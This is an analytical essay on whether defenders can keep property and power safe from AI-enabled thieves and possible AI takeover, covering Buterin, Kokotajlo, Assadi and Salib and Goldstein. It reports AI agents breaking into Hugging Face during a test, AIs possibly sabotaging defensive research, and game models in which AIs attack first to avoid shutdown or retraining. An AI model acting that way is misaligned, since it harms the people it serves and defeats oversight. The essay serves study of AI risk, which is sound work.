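An AI agent that screens payments may not need to match a scammer on every task. If a caller tells a customer a convincing story about a relative in trouble, the agent could stop the payment because the receiving account was opened yesterday, without having to disprove the story. A wholly new kind of lie would be harder to catch, and might fool the agent as well as the customer.

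Running the analyst locally makes it harder for a company or government to turn it against its user, but a purely local agent has access to only one person's messages. It can't identify an address that has already been used to rob a hundred other people unless it gets that information from elsewhere. Buterin recognizes that detecting scams requires information from a large group, and Bono's model of shared warnings leads to much the same advice. Each household's agent would need to receive outside warnings without giving the senders control over it.

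Kokotajlo disputes that loyal AIs will be available. In the ending of *AI 2027* that Buterin discusses, nobody works out how to make AIs loyal to anyone, though the leading company thinks it has. No rival company would have AIs that were both nearly as capable and trustworthy, so nobody could supply the analyst.

Buterin doesn't rely on universal adoption. He suggests that, to prevent a takeover within a few years, it might be enough to give good analysts to politicians, civil servants and some people inside companies, since they make the important decisions. This fallback doesn't work for property, because protecting a finance minister from manipulation doesn't help a pensioner who gets a call from a fake bank.

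### Attacks that might partly fail

Defenses can discourage an attack without being perfect. In Buterin's rough calculation for an airborne disease, better air cuts transmission by a factor of four, prompt warnings to infected people by three, and a modest boost to the immune system by 1.5. Together, these incomplete measures cut transmission by a factor of 18. He argues that an AI already in a powerful position would hesitate to attack if the attack were likely to fail even in part.

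That last step depends on the attacker having a lot to lose. In the earlier break-even example, a thief could keep $5,000 from an account after an attempt costing $5. If failure brings no penalty, the thief breaks even by succeeding once in 1,000 attempts, so the defense has to stop the other 999. If the attacker would instead lose a position worth $1 million by failing, a 1 percent chance of failure costs it $10,000 on average, which is twice the most it could gain.

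An AI that already runs much of an economy is like the attacker with the $1 million position, and an anonymous thief abroad is like the one who loses $5. Buterin's point about deterrence therefore applies much better to takeover than to theft. The lesson about stacking defenses is more useful to owners, because several mediocre checks can together push a thief's success rate very low, as long as the thief can't beat them all with the same trick.

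Buterin names three preconditions for this kind of defense to work:

- Local authorities, human or AI, must control physical security, and they must not all be puppets of the leading AI.
- The leading AI must be unable to hack everyone's defenses and disable them all at once.
- No single AI may control the flow of information so thoroughly that people no longer want to defend themselves.

He sees the first precondition as an open choice. Governments could all come to depend on one supplier, such as the data company Palantir, or they could use locally developed and open-source systems. His case for secure software is meant to support the second precondition. The third relies on loyal analysts and on an internet less dominated by a few platforms.

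Kokotajlo agrees that meeting these conditions could prevent a sudden, total defeat, but he doesn't think it would be enough to win the war that followed. A French power grid that resists superintelligent hacking would be of limited use if France had to fight an army of robots built by the American and Chinese economies. In the same discussion, Lukas Finnveden doubts that local police forces could stand up to a national military. He adds that AIs with separate origins might all be misaligned and collude.

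For property, the second precondition seems the most worth watching. If every bank used the same defensive agent, a thief who found a way to fool it could use it against all their customers. With different systems, the other banks would at least have time to react after one was fooled, although each system might be a little worse than the best available.

### Armor and police

Buterin wants defense to rely more on making potential victims hard to harm ("armor the sheep") and less on finding and stopping attackers ("hunt down all the wolves"). He worries that the second approach, taken to its limit, requires one dominant power to watch everybody. A hostile AI could also take over that surveillance system and use it to attack.

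Kokotajlo also prefers armor where it is feasible, but he says it often isn't. Societies deal with murder by pursuing murderers, because giving everyone body armor would be impractical. He would decide case by case, and he thinks superintelligence is a case where the most powerful AIs have to be aligned.

The two are closer than their slogans suggest. Buterin himself wrote in *My techno-optimism* that nobody wants a world where everyone has to wear literal body armor, and that defensive technology won't work in every domain. They disagree about how much it can protect.

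Owners rely on both security and the police, and the best mix depends on what they own. The police have a fair chance of finding whoever moves into a stolen house, but little chance of catching a stranger who empties a crypto wallet from abroad, so the wallet needs stronger security.

The research on car theft complicates Buterin's preference for protecting potential victims over catching attackers. LoJack, a hidden car transmitter, helps catch thieves, and most of its benefit went to people who hadn't bought it. Visible protection, by contrast, can lead thieves to target the neighbors instead. This is a good reason to protect everyone, as d/acc proposes, because displacement is a problem only while some people remain unprotected. That may be the best argument for applying Buterin's program to household property, though he doesn't make it himself.

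### Who would build the defenses, and when

Abram Demski, an AI safety researcher, raises a more basic objection to Buterin's reply to *AI 2027*. In that scenario, all the best AIs belong to one coalition, so people would have to get any defensive technology from the same AIs they need to defend against. The AIs could fail to invent a device that might block a takeover, or they could supply a poor version. Even hundreds of AI companies might not help, because they would probably train their systems with similar methods on similar data.

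Tom Davidson, who studies the effects of rapid AI progress, replied that such sabotage would be risky for the AIs. A company could ask its AI for the 50 most promising defensive projects and ask human experts for their own list. If the AI missed an excellent idea that the experts had found, that would be some evidence of misalignment. Kokotajlo doubted that anyone would act on such evidence. He compared it to OpenAI's corporate governance. Outside experts could easily list reforms that the company isn't pursuing, he said, yet there is no consensus that this proves bad intentions.

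Demski's objection is strongest if the leading AIs are working together against people. A household facing human thieves has less reason to fear that its bank's security software is secretly helping them. His remark about similar training is harder to dismiss because, even without a conspiracy, defensive agents from different companies could share a weakness that none of the companies knows about.

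Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, said he hadn't yet read Buterin's essay, so he was responding to the general hope that defensive AI will stay ahead of destructive AI. He asked where he could find the AI that talks people out of AI-induced psychosis (delusions that develop through conversations with chatbots), and why nobody had built it beforehand. He added that even after Covid-19, governments did not shut down research that makes viruses more dangerous, let alone invest massively in preventive defenses.

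The history of anti-scam tools mostly supports him, since databases of scam sites are compiled only after the sites appear. Buterin's own examples of success, such as cleaner air and the recovering ozone layer, also came after the damage had begun. But a late defense is far more useful against theft than against extinction. After the first thousand people lose money to a new scam, the next million can still get a warning, though the first thousand won't get their money back unless somebody compensates them.

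Kokotajlo and Davidson also disagree about how late a defense can safely arrive. Kokotajlo fears that aligned AIs six months behind a misaligned superintelligence would lose to it. He would feel better if several American companies stayed within three months of the leader, but he expects the extra work of making an AI safe to set a careful company back by more than that. Davidson replied that rolling out physical infrastructure and carrying out a takeover both take years, so a six-month lag "seems fine".

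Davidson's argument is a good one for threats that involve building things. Thieves who need robots to occupy houses would have to manufacture them first, which would give owners time to respond, so a modest lag in defense might be tolerable. The argument doesn't work for software, because a new method of breaking into crypto wallets can spread around the world in a day, and a six-month lag would give thieves time to empty a great many of them.

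In *d/acc*, Buterin says the most compelling criticism of his first essay was that superintelligence might arrive in a few years, before anyone could build all these defenses. If liability rules weren't enough, he would support a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 percent for a year or two at a critical moment. Large AI chips might, for example, need weekly approval from three international bodies to keep running.

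Buterin regards this as a stopgap. As a rule of thumb, he expects laptops to match today's supercomputers in about five years. This matters for theft as well as for takeover, because limiting the best hacking tools to a few vetted users can give owners only about five years to prepare, by his estimate.

### Paying for defense and spreading it

Someone has to pay for defensive tools that are given to everyone, and open tools often make little money because anyone can copy them. Buterin wants new ways to fund such public goods. One of his proposals, called deep funding, first asks human jurors narrow questions, such as which of two projects contributed more to a third. Competing AI models then estimate the answers to the remaining questions, and the system gives the most weight to the combination of models that best matches the jurors' answers. These estimates would determine how the money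 is divided, so obscure code that thousands of wallets depend on might get some of it.

He also suggests holding the owners or operators of equipment liable if an AI hacks it and uses it to cause catastrophic harm. This would give a large company a reason to protect its servers even when most of the damage would fall on others. Extending the rule to ordinary theft would need care, because a family could be sued after a thief hacked their home router and used it to rob a stranger.

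Access to the AI itself matters as much as access to particular tools. In *My response to AI 2027*, Buterin argues that defense becomes unrealistic when one actor gets very far ahead, so it is dangerous to treat open-source AI as simply bad. Kokotajlo agrees, and also rejects the idea that building one dominant, aligned AI is the only way forward. "Balance of power" goes further and supports mandated diffusion, meaning rules that require leading developers to let their technology spread. Buterin had raised a version of this idea in *My techno-optimism*, asking whether a ban on extremely advanced AI research might be more popular if governments also required developers to open-source the models they could still build.

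Diffusion also helps thieves, since people already strip the safeguards from open models, as Yonathan Arbel pointed out in the LessWrong discussion. Mandated diffusion is good for owners only if defenders gain more from the same model than attackers do, and Buterin's argument that they do rests mainly on secure software. More broadly, he tries to improve defenders' odds by choosing tools that are naturally better for protecting than for destroying, such as a wallet that explains what its owner is signing.

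Buterin also doesn't expect power to stay spread out without effort. Ethereum's developers didn't want any one program to run more than half of the network, and it took a deliberate campaign to bring the leading program's share down from above 70 percent to under 45 percent. He worries that a balance among superintelligent AIs would be much less stable, because the strongest could improve itself and pull away from the rest. Even a stable balance among AIs wouldn't guarantee that people kept their share of the wealth. That depends partly on the strategy-stealing assumption, which is that humans with aligned AI can match any strategy open to an unaligned AI.

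## The case that attackers keep the advantage

Several groups of security researchers doubt that defenders can benefit from AI as much as attackers can, at least for now. Guo, Potter and colleagues (2025), in *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape*, concluded that advanced AI would probably help attackers more in the short term. Happe, Cito and Wachter (2026) reached the same conclusion in *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security*. Both groups think defenders may catch up eventually. They argue that even the same AI is more useful to attackers, because attackers can act on unreliable answers and don't have to keep anything running.

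### Owners who weren't worth attacking

Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026) write in *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* that a shortage of skilled people has limited attackers for more than a decade. Attackers could either spend months on one rich target or run the same crude attack against thousands of poor ones. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025) call these options depth and breadth in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, and argue that AI will let attackers have both.

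One way to estimate the value of an attack is to multiply the profit per victim by the number of victims, then subtract the cost of finding a flaw and building the attack. A program with 10,000 users is cheaper to attack than one with 10 million, but not 1,000 times cheaper, so thieves have mostly left small programs alone. AI could reduce the cost of finding the flaw. It could also raise the profit per victim by searching each victim's files for whatever they would pay most to keep private.

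In one test, researchers had an AI model examine 200 browser extensions with fewer than 1,000 users each. It flagged 54 possible flaws. The researchers checked them by hand and confirmed 19, three of them serious. The search cost $270, or $90 per serious flaw. The researchers thought this was too expensive to be worthwhile for a thief in 2025, but expected falling prices to change that.

Happe and colleagues cite Anthropic's claim that its Claude Mythos Preview model found thousands of previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers in 2026. Carlini and colleagues' earlier statement that AI was not yet good at finding new flaws in popular software is out of date.

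### One success is enough

Guo and colleagues rely partly on an old argument in computer security that an attacker needs only one successful exploit, while a defender must guard against all of them. AI makes this more worrying if it lets an attacker try every possible way in instead of a few.

But a thief who gets in still has to get away with the property. That can mean finding something valuable, moving it, turning it into spendable money and leaving no traces that lead to an arrest or a refund. The defender needs to succeed only once along the way. If a theft has five steps and the thief has a 50 percent chance of getting through each one undetected, about 3 percent of attempts will succeed.

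A low chance of success per attempt does little to protect the owner if the thief can fail without consequence, because 100 independent attempts would give a 96 percent chance of at least one success. If the bank freezes the account after three failed attempts, the chance falls to 9 percent. Extra steps therefore protect owners mainly when somebody responds to the failures.

Carlini and colleagues gave an AI model control of a customer's session on a real bank's website, and it ordered a $500 transfer using about $3 worth of computing. A real thief would have failed, because the bank asks for a second confirmation before sending money to a new recipient.

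One successful theft also usually gets the thief only one owner's property. The exception is a target whose capture gives the attacker everything else. *AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World* (otto.barten and Martin, 2025) is mainly about this exception, as it applies to AI systems that might try to take over the world. Its "single domain theorem" holds that if an attacker can win in one domain, such as hacking or biological weapons, and winning there is enough for a takeover, then the whole defense fails.

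The theorem is true almost by definition, so the disagreement is about whether any single domain is sufficient. For a household's property it usually isn't, because a thief who steals the key to a crypto wallet still doesn't own the house. The theorem is more worrying for property that depends on one shared system, such as a country's only share register.

### Mistakes, repairs and fake reports

Attackers can also tolerate unreliable AI. Carlini and colleagues point out that if 10 percent of attempted exploits fail because the AI imagined a flaw, the attacker loses only 10 percent of the potential value. Guo and colleagues contrast this with a defender, who can miss an attack or disrupt legitimate activity with a false alarm. A bank that handles a million honest payments a day and wrongly blocks 0.1 percent of them will have 1,000 angry customers every day.

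The size of the difference depends on what each side does with a doubtful result. The researchers had to check all 54 flagged extension flaws themselves, and 35 were wrong, so errors still made work for the attacking side. A defender can reduce the harm from errors by responding mildly, for instance by asking a customer to confirm a payment instead of freezing the account. *Cybersecurity AI* (2025) found attack and defense nearly equal in hacking contests that penalized teams for letting their services go down.

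Repairs are a more serious problem for defenders. Before installing a patch, an organization has to test it, resolve conflicts with other software and roll it out to every machine. Guo and colleagues cite an average of 471 days for hospital systems. Meanwhile, attackers can study the published patch to learn what it fixes, then look for systems that don't have it yet. Some flaws never get a patch. Carlini and colleagues reported the extension flaws to the developers, and only one developer replied.

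Guo and colleagues also hypothesize that, because AI searches are partly random, attackers and defenders may find different flaws in the same program, so defenders could fix a great many without fixing the ones attackers use. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's ten-flaw example, if each side finds five flaws, attackers keep an average of 2.5 usable ones when both search at random, none when both find the same five, and five when they find entirely different ones. The effect of better search tools therefore depends heavily on how much the two sides' discoveries overlap, which Guo and colleagues don't measure.

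Some evidence suggests that defenders can keep up when software flaws are found faster. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026) found that large American technology firms with early access to Mythos Preview disclosed many more flaws, fixed them as quickly as before and saw no rise in the number exploited. But these firms are among the best-staffed in the world, and they had the model while most attackers did not. A hospital or a small landlord's software supplier may do much worse.

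AI can also create extra work for defenders by producing fake reports of flaws. Przymus and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Bug Reports as a Security Risk*, wrote misleading reports intended to make an automated repair tool introduce harmful changes. The reports cost about $0.0003 each to generate, and 90 percent of them led the tool to write the kind of patch the attacker wanted. Filtering cost on the order of $0.001 per report and failed to stop most of the attacks. Running the repair tool cost about $1 per report. An attacker could therefore generate 1,000 fake reports for 30 cents, and the defender would spend about $1,000 running the tool on them.

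Happe and colleagues cite this work for the claim that attack is three orders of magnitude cheaper than defense. The original's rounded figures give a gap of about one order of magnitude for filtering and four for running the repair tool. Neither figure measures the offense-defense balance for property. A harmful patch does not by itself take any property, and a project can refuse to install machine-written patches until a person has read them. That review takes time, and an attacker who only wants to exhaust the reviewers may be satisfied with the delay.

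Happe and colleagues describe how people hoping for a reward sent a flood of worthless AI-written security reports to the volunteers behind cURL, a networking tool used on billions of devices. The senders apparently had no plan to overwhelm them. The share of valid reports fell from a long-term 15 percent to 5 percent in 2025, and the project stopped paying for reports in early 2026. Reports have since improved so much that cURL's founder says he spends hours a day on good ones. The maintainers also use AI tools. The flood of worthless reports therefore seems to have been partly a temporary result of weak AI and cash rewards, though good reports also take people's time.

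### Thieves who ignore the law

A defensive agent has to obey the law because its owner is liable for what it does, and otto.barten and Martin argue that this could be a major disadvantage. A hostile AI can copy itself onto any server it manages to hack and use stolen money to hire people, while a private security company's AI may have few legal options outside its clients' own systems. They suggest that governments could run defensive AI with wider powers, as a police force, an army or a secret service. But AI police could act only within their own state's territory and after somebody broke the law, and an AI army sent abroad could start a war.

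People who think attackers will keep the advantage also doubt that honest AI systems could crowd out hostile ones by taking all the profitable work, because theft is profitable work that law-abiding systems can't take.

Defenders, however, may have money, staff, public trust and the cooperation of the authorities. The law helps owners even more. Obeying it makes a thief harder to fight but property much easier to keep afterwards, because courts and banks can undo some thefts and thieves get less for property they have to hide.

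The defender's advantage is smallest when the property is in a crypto wallet or the thief is in a country that won't cooperate. It disappears when the taker uses the law, because someone can openly file a baseless claim against a small landlord and keep whatever the court awards.

### Asymmetries that favor defenders

Attackers also have handicaps. In *Whetstones*, Luo (2026) built an adaptive attacking program and a system to detect it, and lists six principles of the contest between them. Luo counts five as favoring defense and one as neutral. The last column gives a possible weakness in each principle.

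| Luo's principle | Favors | Possible weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Getting around a fixed rule is free, but imitating a computer's normal behavior is expensive | Defense | Normal behavior changes, which causes false alarms |
| Every way of surviving exposes something, and only inactivity reduces all exposure | Neutral | A patient thief can afford to wait |
| Defenders learn from huge stores of past records, while attackers must learn from live attempts | Defense | Attackers may be able to practice on their own copy of the defense |
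| Each new method of evasion gives defenders something else to notice | Defense | Small owners may have nobody watching |
| One rule can protect millions of machines, while attackers must adapt to each setting | Defense | AI makes adapting cheaper |
| Defenders can't forget an attack once they discover it, and the attacker doesn't choose when that happens | Defense | A thief may have spent the money by then |

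The list is a framework, and Luo did not measure how much each item matters, but he ties a few of his claims to his tests. For example, his detector could learn from 884,000 records of harmless activity, while each version of the attacking program got one result from a ten-minute trial.

The tests gave mixed results. The attacking program completed its tasks undetected by four existing security products running together, but Luo's system caught it 93 percent of the time. A later version of the program evolved to survive all three of its trials undetected. On public data from simulated attacks, Luo's system detected between 22 and 87 percent of the attackers' actions, and did worst when they behaved most like ordinary users. About a week after its training data ended, it was also flagging 5 to 24 percent of harmless events, enough false alarms to make it hard to run a bank.

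One rule can protect millions of machines, and this is probably the most important principle for households because it spreads the cost of defense over many customers. But it works only when millions of people use the same system and somebody maintains it. The neglected browser extensions that Carlini and colleagues examined meet neither condition. Attackers therefore seem most likely to keep their advantage in small, badly maintained systems, especially where nobody can reverse a theft.

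Guo and colleagues see a related difference between large and small defenders. Large organizations have far more computing power and expertise than most individual attackers, and they could eventually use AI to build software that is proven secure. Smaller organizations may give up some defense because it has become too expensive, as the owner does in the simplified model.

### Restricting AI and policing its use

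People who expect attackers to keep the advantage tend to want limits on who can use the most dangerous AI. Happe and colleagues generally like open models but recommend that developers keep models with offensive hacking skills closed and check users' identities. Guo and colleagues support differential access, which gives vetted defenders a capability before, or instead of, the general public.

Zhuo and colleagues think access controls will fail once capable models are widely available, because attackers can use open models or build their own. They want defenders to train attacking agents first, confine them to audited test environments, and pass on what those agents learn to agents that can only defend. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face were supposed to be taking a test, which is a reason for caution about this plan.

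The same incident shows that restrictions on AI models can hinder defenders. Happe and colleagues report that when Hugging Face investigated the break-in, its preferred AI model's cybersecurity safeguards blocked its requests, so the company had to use an open model instead. A household's bank could face the same problem during a theft.

Policing is the other main remedy. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argues in "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" (2019) that if some future technology made it easy for a few people to devastate civilization, preventing this might take far more intensive policing and much stronger global governance than exist today. The case for such measures is weaker for theft, because a society can survive many thefts and compensate the victims, and most thieves want the property they take to keep its value.

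Steven Byrnes discusses hostile AI in "What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?" (2022). An AGI is an AI with roughly human abilities across the board. In a comment on otto.barten and Martin's post, Seth Herd recommended the essay for its discussion of nuclear weapons, which he sees as the biggest risk. Herd concludes that the only workable long-term strategy is probably either to stop the spread of AGI or to have a "benevolent takeover".

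Any AI strong enough to police the others would have to be aligned itself, as otto.barten and Martin stress. They want AI police and armies to reliably follow the intentions of a country's political leaders. Kokotajlo made a similar point in reply to Buterin.

### When the enforcer takes the property

An aligned enforcer that works for a government protects owners only while the government wants to protect them. A police AI that can trace and freeze any stolen payment can also freeze the savings of the government's opponents. If it is much stronger than every private defense, owners cannot resist it.

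Suppose thieves take 1 percent of a family's property each year. With no growth, the family has 74 percent left after 30 years. Now suppose a powerful enforcer ends all theft but has a 2 percent chance each year of confiscating everything. The family then has only a 55 percent chance of still owning anything after 30 years. These figures are invented, and a well-governed state might pose a far smaller risk, but they show that an enforcer can eliminate crime and still leave owners less secure.

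Companies and governments that control access to the best AI could cause a milder form of the same problem. Happe and colleagues worry that these gatekeepers might restrict access unfairly and note that most closed models come from American or Chinese companies. The early release of Mythos Preview to a few American firms left firms elsewhere without the same protection. Happe and colleagues mention international oversight modeled on the agency that inspects nuclear programs, but they think current politics favor an arms race.

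Some of the limits that hamper AI police also protect owners from them. A force that can act only after a crime, and only within its own territory, will miss some thieves, but it will also find it harder to seize property from innocent people. Theft is also easier to insure against than confiscation by the state, because an insurer can compensate the few families that thieves rob each year but probably couldn't pay everyone after a general confiscation. The state might also have taken the insurer's money.

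## The case that shared interest in property protects owners

Hardly anyone could defend their home against an armed gang, the police or an army, or their savings against the bank that holds them. Yet most owners keep their property. One explanation is that people strong enough to take property usually own some themselves, so they want ownership to be secure. If AIs had the same reason to want secure ownership, people might keep what they own even if attacks were easy and they could no longer resist them.

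In *The case for AI property rights*, Guive Assadi illustrates this with Alaska. Assadi is chief of staff at Mechanize, which sells training environments to AI developers. Alaska's wealth, excluding federal property, is roughly $1 trillion. The other 49 states could amend the Constitution to strip Alaskans of their rights, then win any war that followed. Goodwill is part of the reason they don't, but Assadi thinks the bigger reason is that owners everywhere else would fear being next, and people who expect to lose their property work and invest less. Taking Alaska's wealth would give every other American about $3,000, so they would be worse off if this fear cost them more than that.

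Assadi's main historical evidence is War Communism, the policy of 1918 to 1921 under which the Bolsheviks nationalized industry without compensation, requisitioned peasants' crops and eliminated private trade. In AXRP's *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, a podcast interview with Daniel Filan, he said that industrial output fell by 80 percent and the grain harvest by 40 percent. Russia was also fighting a civil war, so the policy can't have caused all of the collapse. And the Bolsheviks were taking property from people whose work they needed. Taking it from people who produce nothing might do much less damage, and humans may one day be in that position.

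### Why an AI might respect human property

Assadi wants to give AIs property rights once they have goals that persist from one task to the next. They could then earn wages, own land and shares, and make contracts. Even an AI whose only goal was to get paperclips could spend its income on them. It would need other AIs to honor its contracts and leave its savings alone, so it would depend on the same rule that protects a human's house.

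If some AIs took everything humans own, the other AIs would learn that owners lose their property when they are too weak to resist. In the interview, Assadi imagines three kinds of AI, called A, B and C systems, from weakest to best. The A systems do useful work today, but better systems will probably make them obsolete, leaving them with only their savings. If humans had lost their property for being useless, the A systems could expect to lose theirs too. They therefore have a reason to defend human property even if they care nothing for humans.

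The C systems might never need to fear anyone, but they buy from the others and employ them. Assadi suggests that the weaker AIs might refuse to work on the old terms, in effect holding a general strike. The strike could cost the C systems more than the humans' property was worth.

Assadi treats secure property as a focal point, an arrangement that each party follows because it expects the others to, so his argument doesn't require humans to be useful or well liked. He doesn't think such an arrangement depends on a human instinct that AIs would lack, since many hunter-gatherers made skilled hunters share their kills and ridiculed, ostracized or even murdered those who refused. But those groups also show that a society can be stable under a very different rule.

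Assadi says the argument works only if the AIs would lose more than they gained by moving to another focal point. Suppose humans own 10 percent of all wealth and AIs own 90 percent. If the AIs seize the humans' share, they gain 10. If the seizure also adds an 11 percent risk that they will later lose their own property, their expected loss is about 10 too. When humans own only 1 percent, an added risk of about 1 percent is enough to deter the AIs. When humans own half, the AIs can expect to gain from seizing it unless they are certain to lose everything.

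These invented figures leave out lost trade and the cost of fighting. Still, they suggest that human property is least safe when AIs are strong but don't yet own much. This supports Assadi's wish to bring AIs into the property system early.

His proposal would itself take something from some owners, because AI companies own their systems now and their shareholders would no longer be entitled to everything those systems earn. Assadi suggests that a company could keep a stake in its AI's wages, or train the AI to hand over its wages willingly. Filan objected that a company able to train an AI to do that could train it to do anything else the company wanted, so the company wouldn't need property rights for safety. Assadi replied that later AIs might drift from the values of the first ones.

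### Salib and Goldstein's game

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, also want AIs to be able to own property, make contracts and sue for damages, but their argument relies on trade between AIs and humans. They model a game between humans and misaligned AIs, in which the AIs might win a fight but can't be sure of it. Under present law, a company may switch off or retrain an AI whose goals differ from the company's. Either would stop the AI from pursuing its goals, so it has a reason to attack first, and humans who foresee this have a reason to attack before it does.

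Each side can either attack (try to disable the other permanently) or leave the other alone. The payoffs below are illustrative, and the first in each pair is the humans'.

| Humans | AIs | Payoffs without trade | Payoffs with repeated trade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | Attack | 1,000 and 1,000 | 1,000 and 1,000 |
| Attack | Don't attack | 5,000 and 0 | 5,000 and 0 |
| Don't attack | Attack | 0 and 5,000 | 0 and 5,000 |
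| Don't attack | Don't attack | 3,000 and 3,000 | More than 5,000 each |

Without trade, humans do better by attacking whether or not the AIs attack. They get 1,000 instead of nothing if the AIs attack, and 5,000 instead of 3,000 if the AIs hold back. The AIs face the same choice, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma. Both sides attack and get 1,000 each, although each would get 3,000 if both held back.

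The result assumes that offense has the advantage, for which Salib and Goldstein cite Jervis. If defense were strong enough that a one-sided attack earned only 2,500, each side would do best to leave a peaceful opponent alone. Stronger defense would therefore make a shared interest in peace easier to maintain.

Salib and Goldstein doubt that humans could deter AIs by threatening to punish them, because the AIs already expect humans to shut them down. A right not to be deleted might help, but it makes AIs better off at humans' expense. Suppose humans earn 5,000 by exploiting obedient AIs, as in the original game, and give 1,500 back. The AIs then prefer obeying to fighting, and humans keep 3,500, more than the 3,000 they would get by leaving the AIs alone. If exploitation brings in only 3,999, no such bargain is possible, because AIs need more than 1,000 to obey, which leaves humans with less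 than 3,000.

Trade can benefit both sides, as it might if an AI designed a vaccine in return for computing time. Courts can enforce such small deals, but they couldn't enforce a promise not to destroy humanity, because the courts might not survive the breach. In the model, each completed trade gives both sides 3. After 1,667 trades each has 5,001, slightly more than it could have gained from a successful attack.

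In Salib and Goldstein's model, a side that expects an attack still gets 1,000 by attacking and nothing by trading. Peace therefore requires each side to trust that the other will choose it too, which is a weaker result than their conclusion that cooperation becomes the dominant strategy. The trades must also have no known end. If both sides knew which trade would be last, each could attack then without losing future business, and fear of this would give both a reason to attack sooner.

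Impatience matters more than Salib and Goldstein suggest. They leave it out of their model and say that including it would generally mean more trades were needed. But if each trade is worth a fraction *d* less than the one before, because it comes later or might never happen, an endless series is worth only 3/*d*, which exceeds 5,000 only when *d* is below 0.06 percent. That limit equals a loss in value of about 20 percent a year with one trade a day, but only about 3 percent a year with one trade a week. The model also keeps the prize for attacking fixed, although there would be more to seize as both sides got richer.

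Salib and Goldstein cite evidence that trade reduces violence among humans. Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious conflict today. In a randomized trial, Israelis given the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks were more likely to vote for peace. These findings support the general mechanism, but the people involved all had something to offer one another.

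### When humans have nothing to sell

AIs might keep hiring humans even after they become better at every job. Salib and Goldstein explain this with the example of a lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour and could do her own taxes in half an hour. That would cost her $500 in lost earnings, so she is better off paying a slower accountant $300. Similarly, an AI short of computer chips might pay humans to maintain its servers and save the chips for more valuable work.

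Whether a shared interest in property protects human owners depends on what the AI is short of. Humans can live without advanced chips but not without energy. If energy is the scarce resource, Salib and Goldstein accept that an AI would have a strong incentive to seize the power supply and let humans starve. Humans could also sell land and other resources, but only until they ran out.

Assadi's argument is meant to cover the period after human labor has lost all its value, when people live entirely from what they own. Filan doubted that it could, because property rights encourage useful people to work and invest, and AIs might deny those rights to humans, who would do neither, while keeping them for everyone who does. Assadi replied that the A systems would fear becoming obsolete themselves. That fear is weaker if companies can keep upgrading old AIs, though Assadi thinks it might be possible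 to upgrade humans as well.

Filan also questioned the general strike, because if the best AIs killed the weaker ones, they could run more copies of themselves on the captured computers. Assadi replied that the weaker AIs could destroy their computers first, and that small, cheap AIs may always be best for simple, repetitive work. Neither could say how hard it would be to protect the computers, so it isn't clear that the weaker AIs could credibly threaten to destroy them.

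### A rule for AIs only

AIs could agree that only AIs can own property. This rule might be as stable as the present one, because it could not exclude any AI. In the American South before the Civil War, slaveholders denied enslaved people almost all property rights while trading securely among themselves for generations.

Assadi replies that most ways of dividing the world into groups don't lead to war, and that coalitions might well mix humans and AIs. He thinks the division between humans and AIs becomes dangerous mainly if humans deny AIs rights, since that gives all AIs the same grievance. This is a good reason to expect less hostility, but it doesn't show that AIs would feel threatened by a seizure. To feel threatened, an AI would have to conclude that humans lost their property because they were weak, rather than because they were human.

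Humans' treatment of animals is a discouraging precedent. People take land from animals and eat them without feeling that their own property is less safe. Assadi says this is because animals can't understand an offer or keep a bargain. He borrows an example from Katja Grace, an AI researcher, who argued that people would happily hire ants to clean pipes if they could communicate with them. Filan wondered whether advanced AIs would likewise see humans as too limited to take part in their more sophisticated arrangements.

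AIs that could coordinate far better than humans might not need the precedent. If they could make binding promises to rob only humans, none would have to fear being next. Assadi doubts they could do this perfectly. Neural networks are hard to inspect, even for the AIs that run on them, and if two AIs jointly built a third to enforce their treaty, one might hide a flaw in it. He adds that Amazon is much better organized than a man selling ice cream on a beach, yet it doesn't take his ice cream. This comparison is less reassuring than it looks, because the seller is protected by courts and police that Amazon doesn't control.

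Filan thought it would be a strange coincidence if humans had already made every major advance in coordination. Assadi answered that several more advances might follow. If so, AIs that had made the first would still fear those that made the second. The danger would then be greatest near the last advance, when the leading AIs no longer expected anyone to surpass them.

### Settlers who kept their own property

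Many groups in history have seized other people's property while keeping property secure among themselves. But Assadi says conquerors rarely took everything. Members of the Aztec royal family became Spanish nobles, and some Indian royal houses kept their lands throughout British rule. He regards the removal of the Cherokees in the 1830s as an exception that hurt the United States, because other tribes stopped trusting its treaties and fought harder.

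The Cherokee case is still awkward for Assadi, who hopes a shared legal system will protect humans. The Cherokee had adopted modern farming and a government similar to the American one, and they had treaties with the United States, so they were at least partly inside such a system. Their removal may have made later wars more expensive, but it didn't make American citizens stop trusting their own land titles.

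Assadi accepts Tasmania as the most plausible case in which seizing everything benefited those who took it. Rising seas had cut the island off about 12,000 years ago, and its small population had lost some of its technology, though scholars dispute how much. Assadi says the British colonists who arrived around 1800 found no central authority to negotiate with. Settlers and Tasmanians killed each other in scattered fighting, and the British moved most of the survivors to a settlement on another island, where many died. The settlers continued to enforce property rights among themselves.

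In the interview, Assadi said AI should be different because the gap between settlers and Tasmanians was enormous from the start and the two had never shared a system of property. Humans and AIs would work together for years before the gap between them became that large, so his argument depends on gradual progress. In his essay he put the chance of a runaway improvement in AI software at 5 to 10 percent, and he accepts that a single AI able to do everything for itself would not need to respect anyone's property.

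Even if Assadi is right, owners could lose a great deal. Thomas Jefferson's policy was to push tribes into selling most of their land once farming had reduced the amount they needed. Assadi considers this policy economically rational, though not necessarily just, and roughly estimates that the tribes might have kept a tenth of their land. Taking part of what people own frightens other owners less than taking everything, especially when it happens through a tax or a change of rules.

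A first seizure could also lead to others. Filan supposed that each AI had a 0.5 percent chance of attempting one. With 100 independent AIs, the chance of at least one attempt would be 39 percent, and each success would give the other AIs less reason to hold back. Assadi agreed that this was worrying but thought AIs might police one another to protect the system. He put the risk of human extinction or enslavement at around 5 to 10 percent if AIs have property rights, and perhaps twice that if they don't.

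### Who will own the galaxies?

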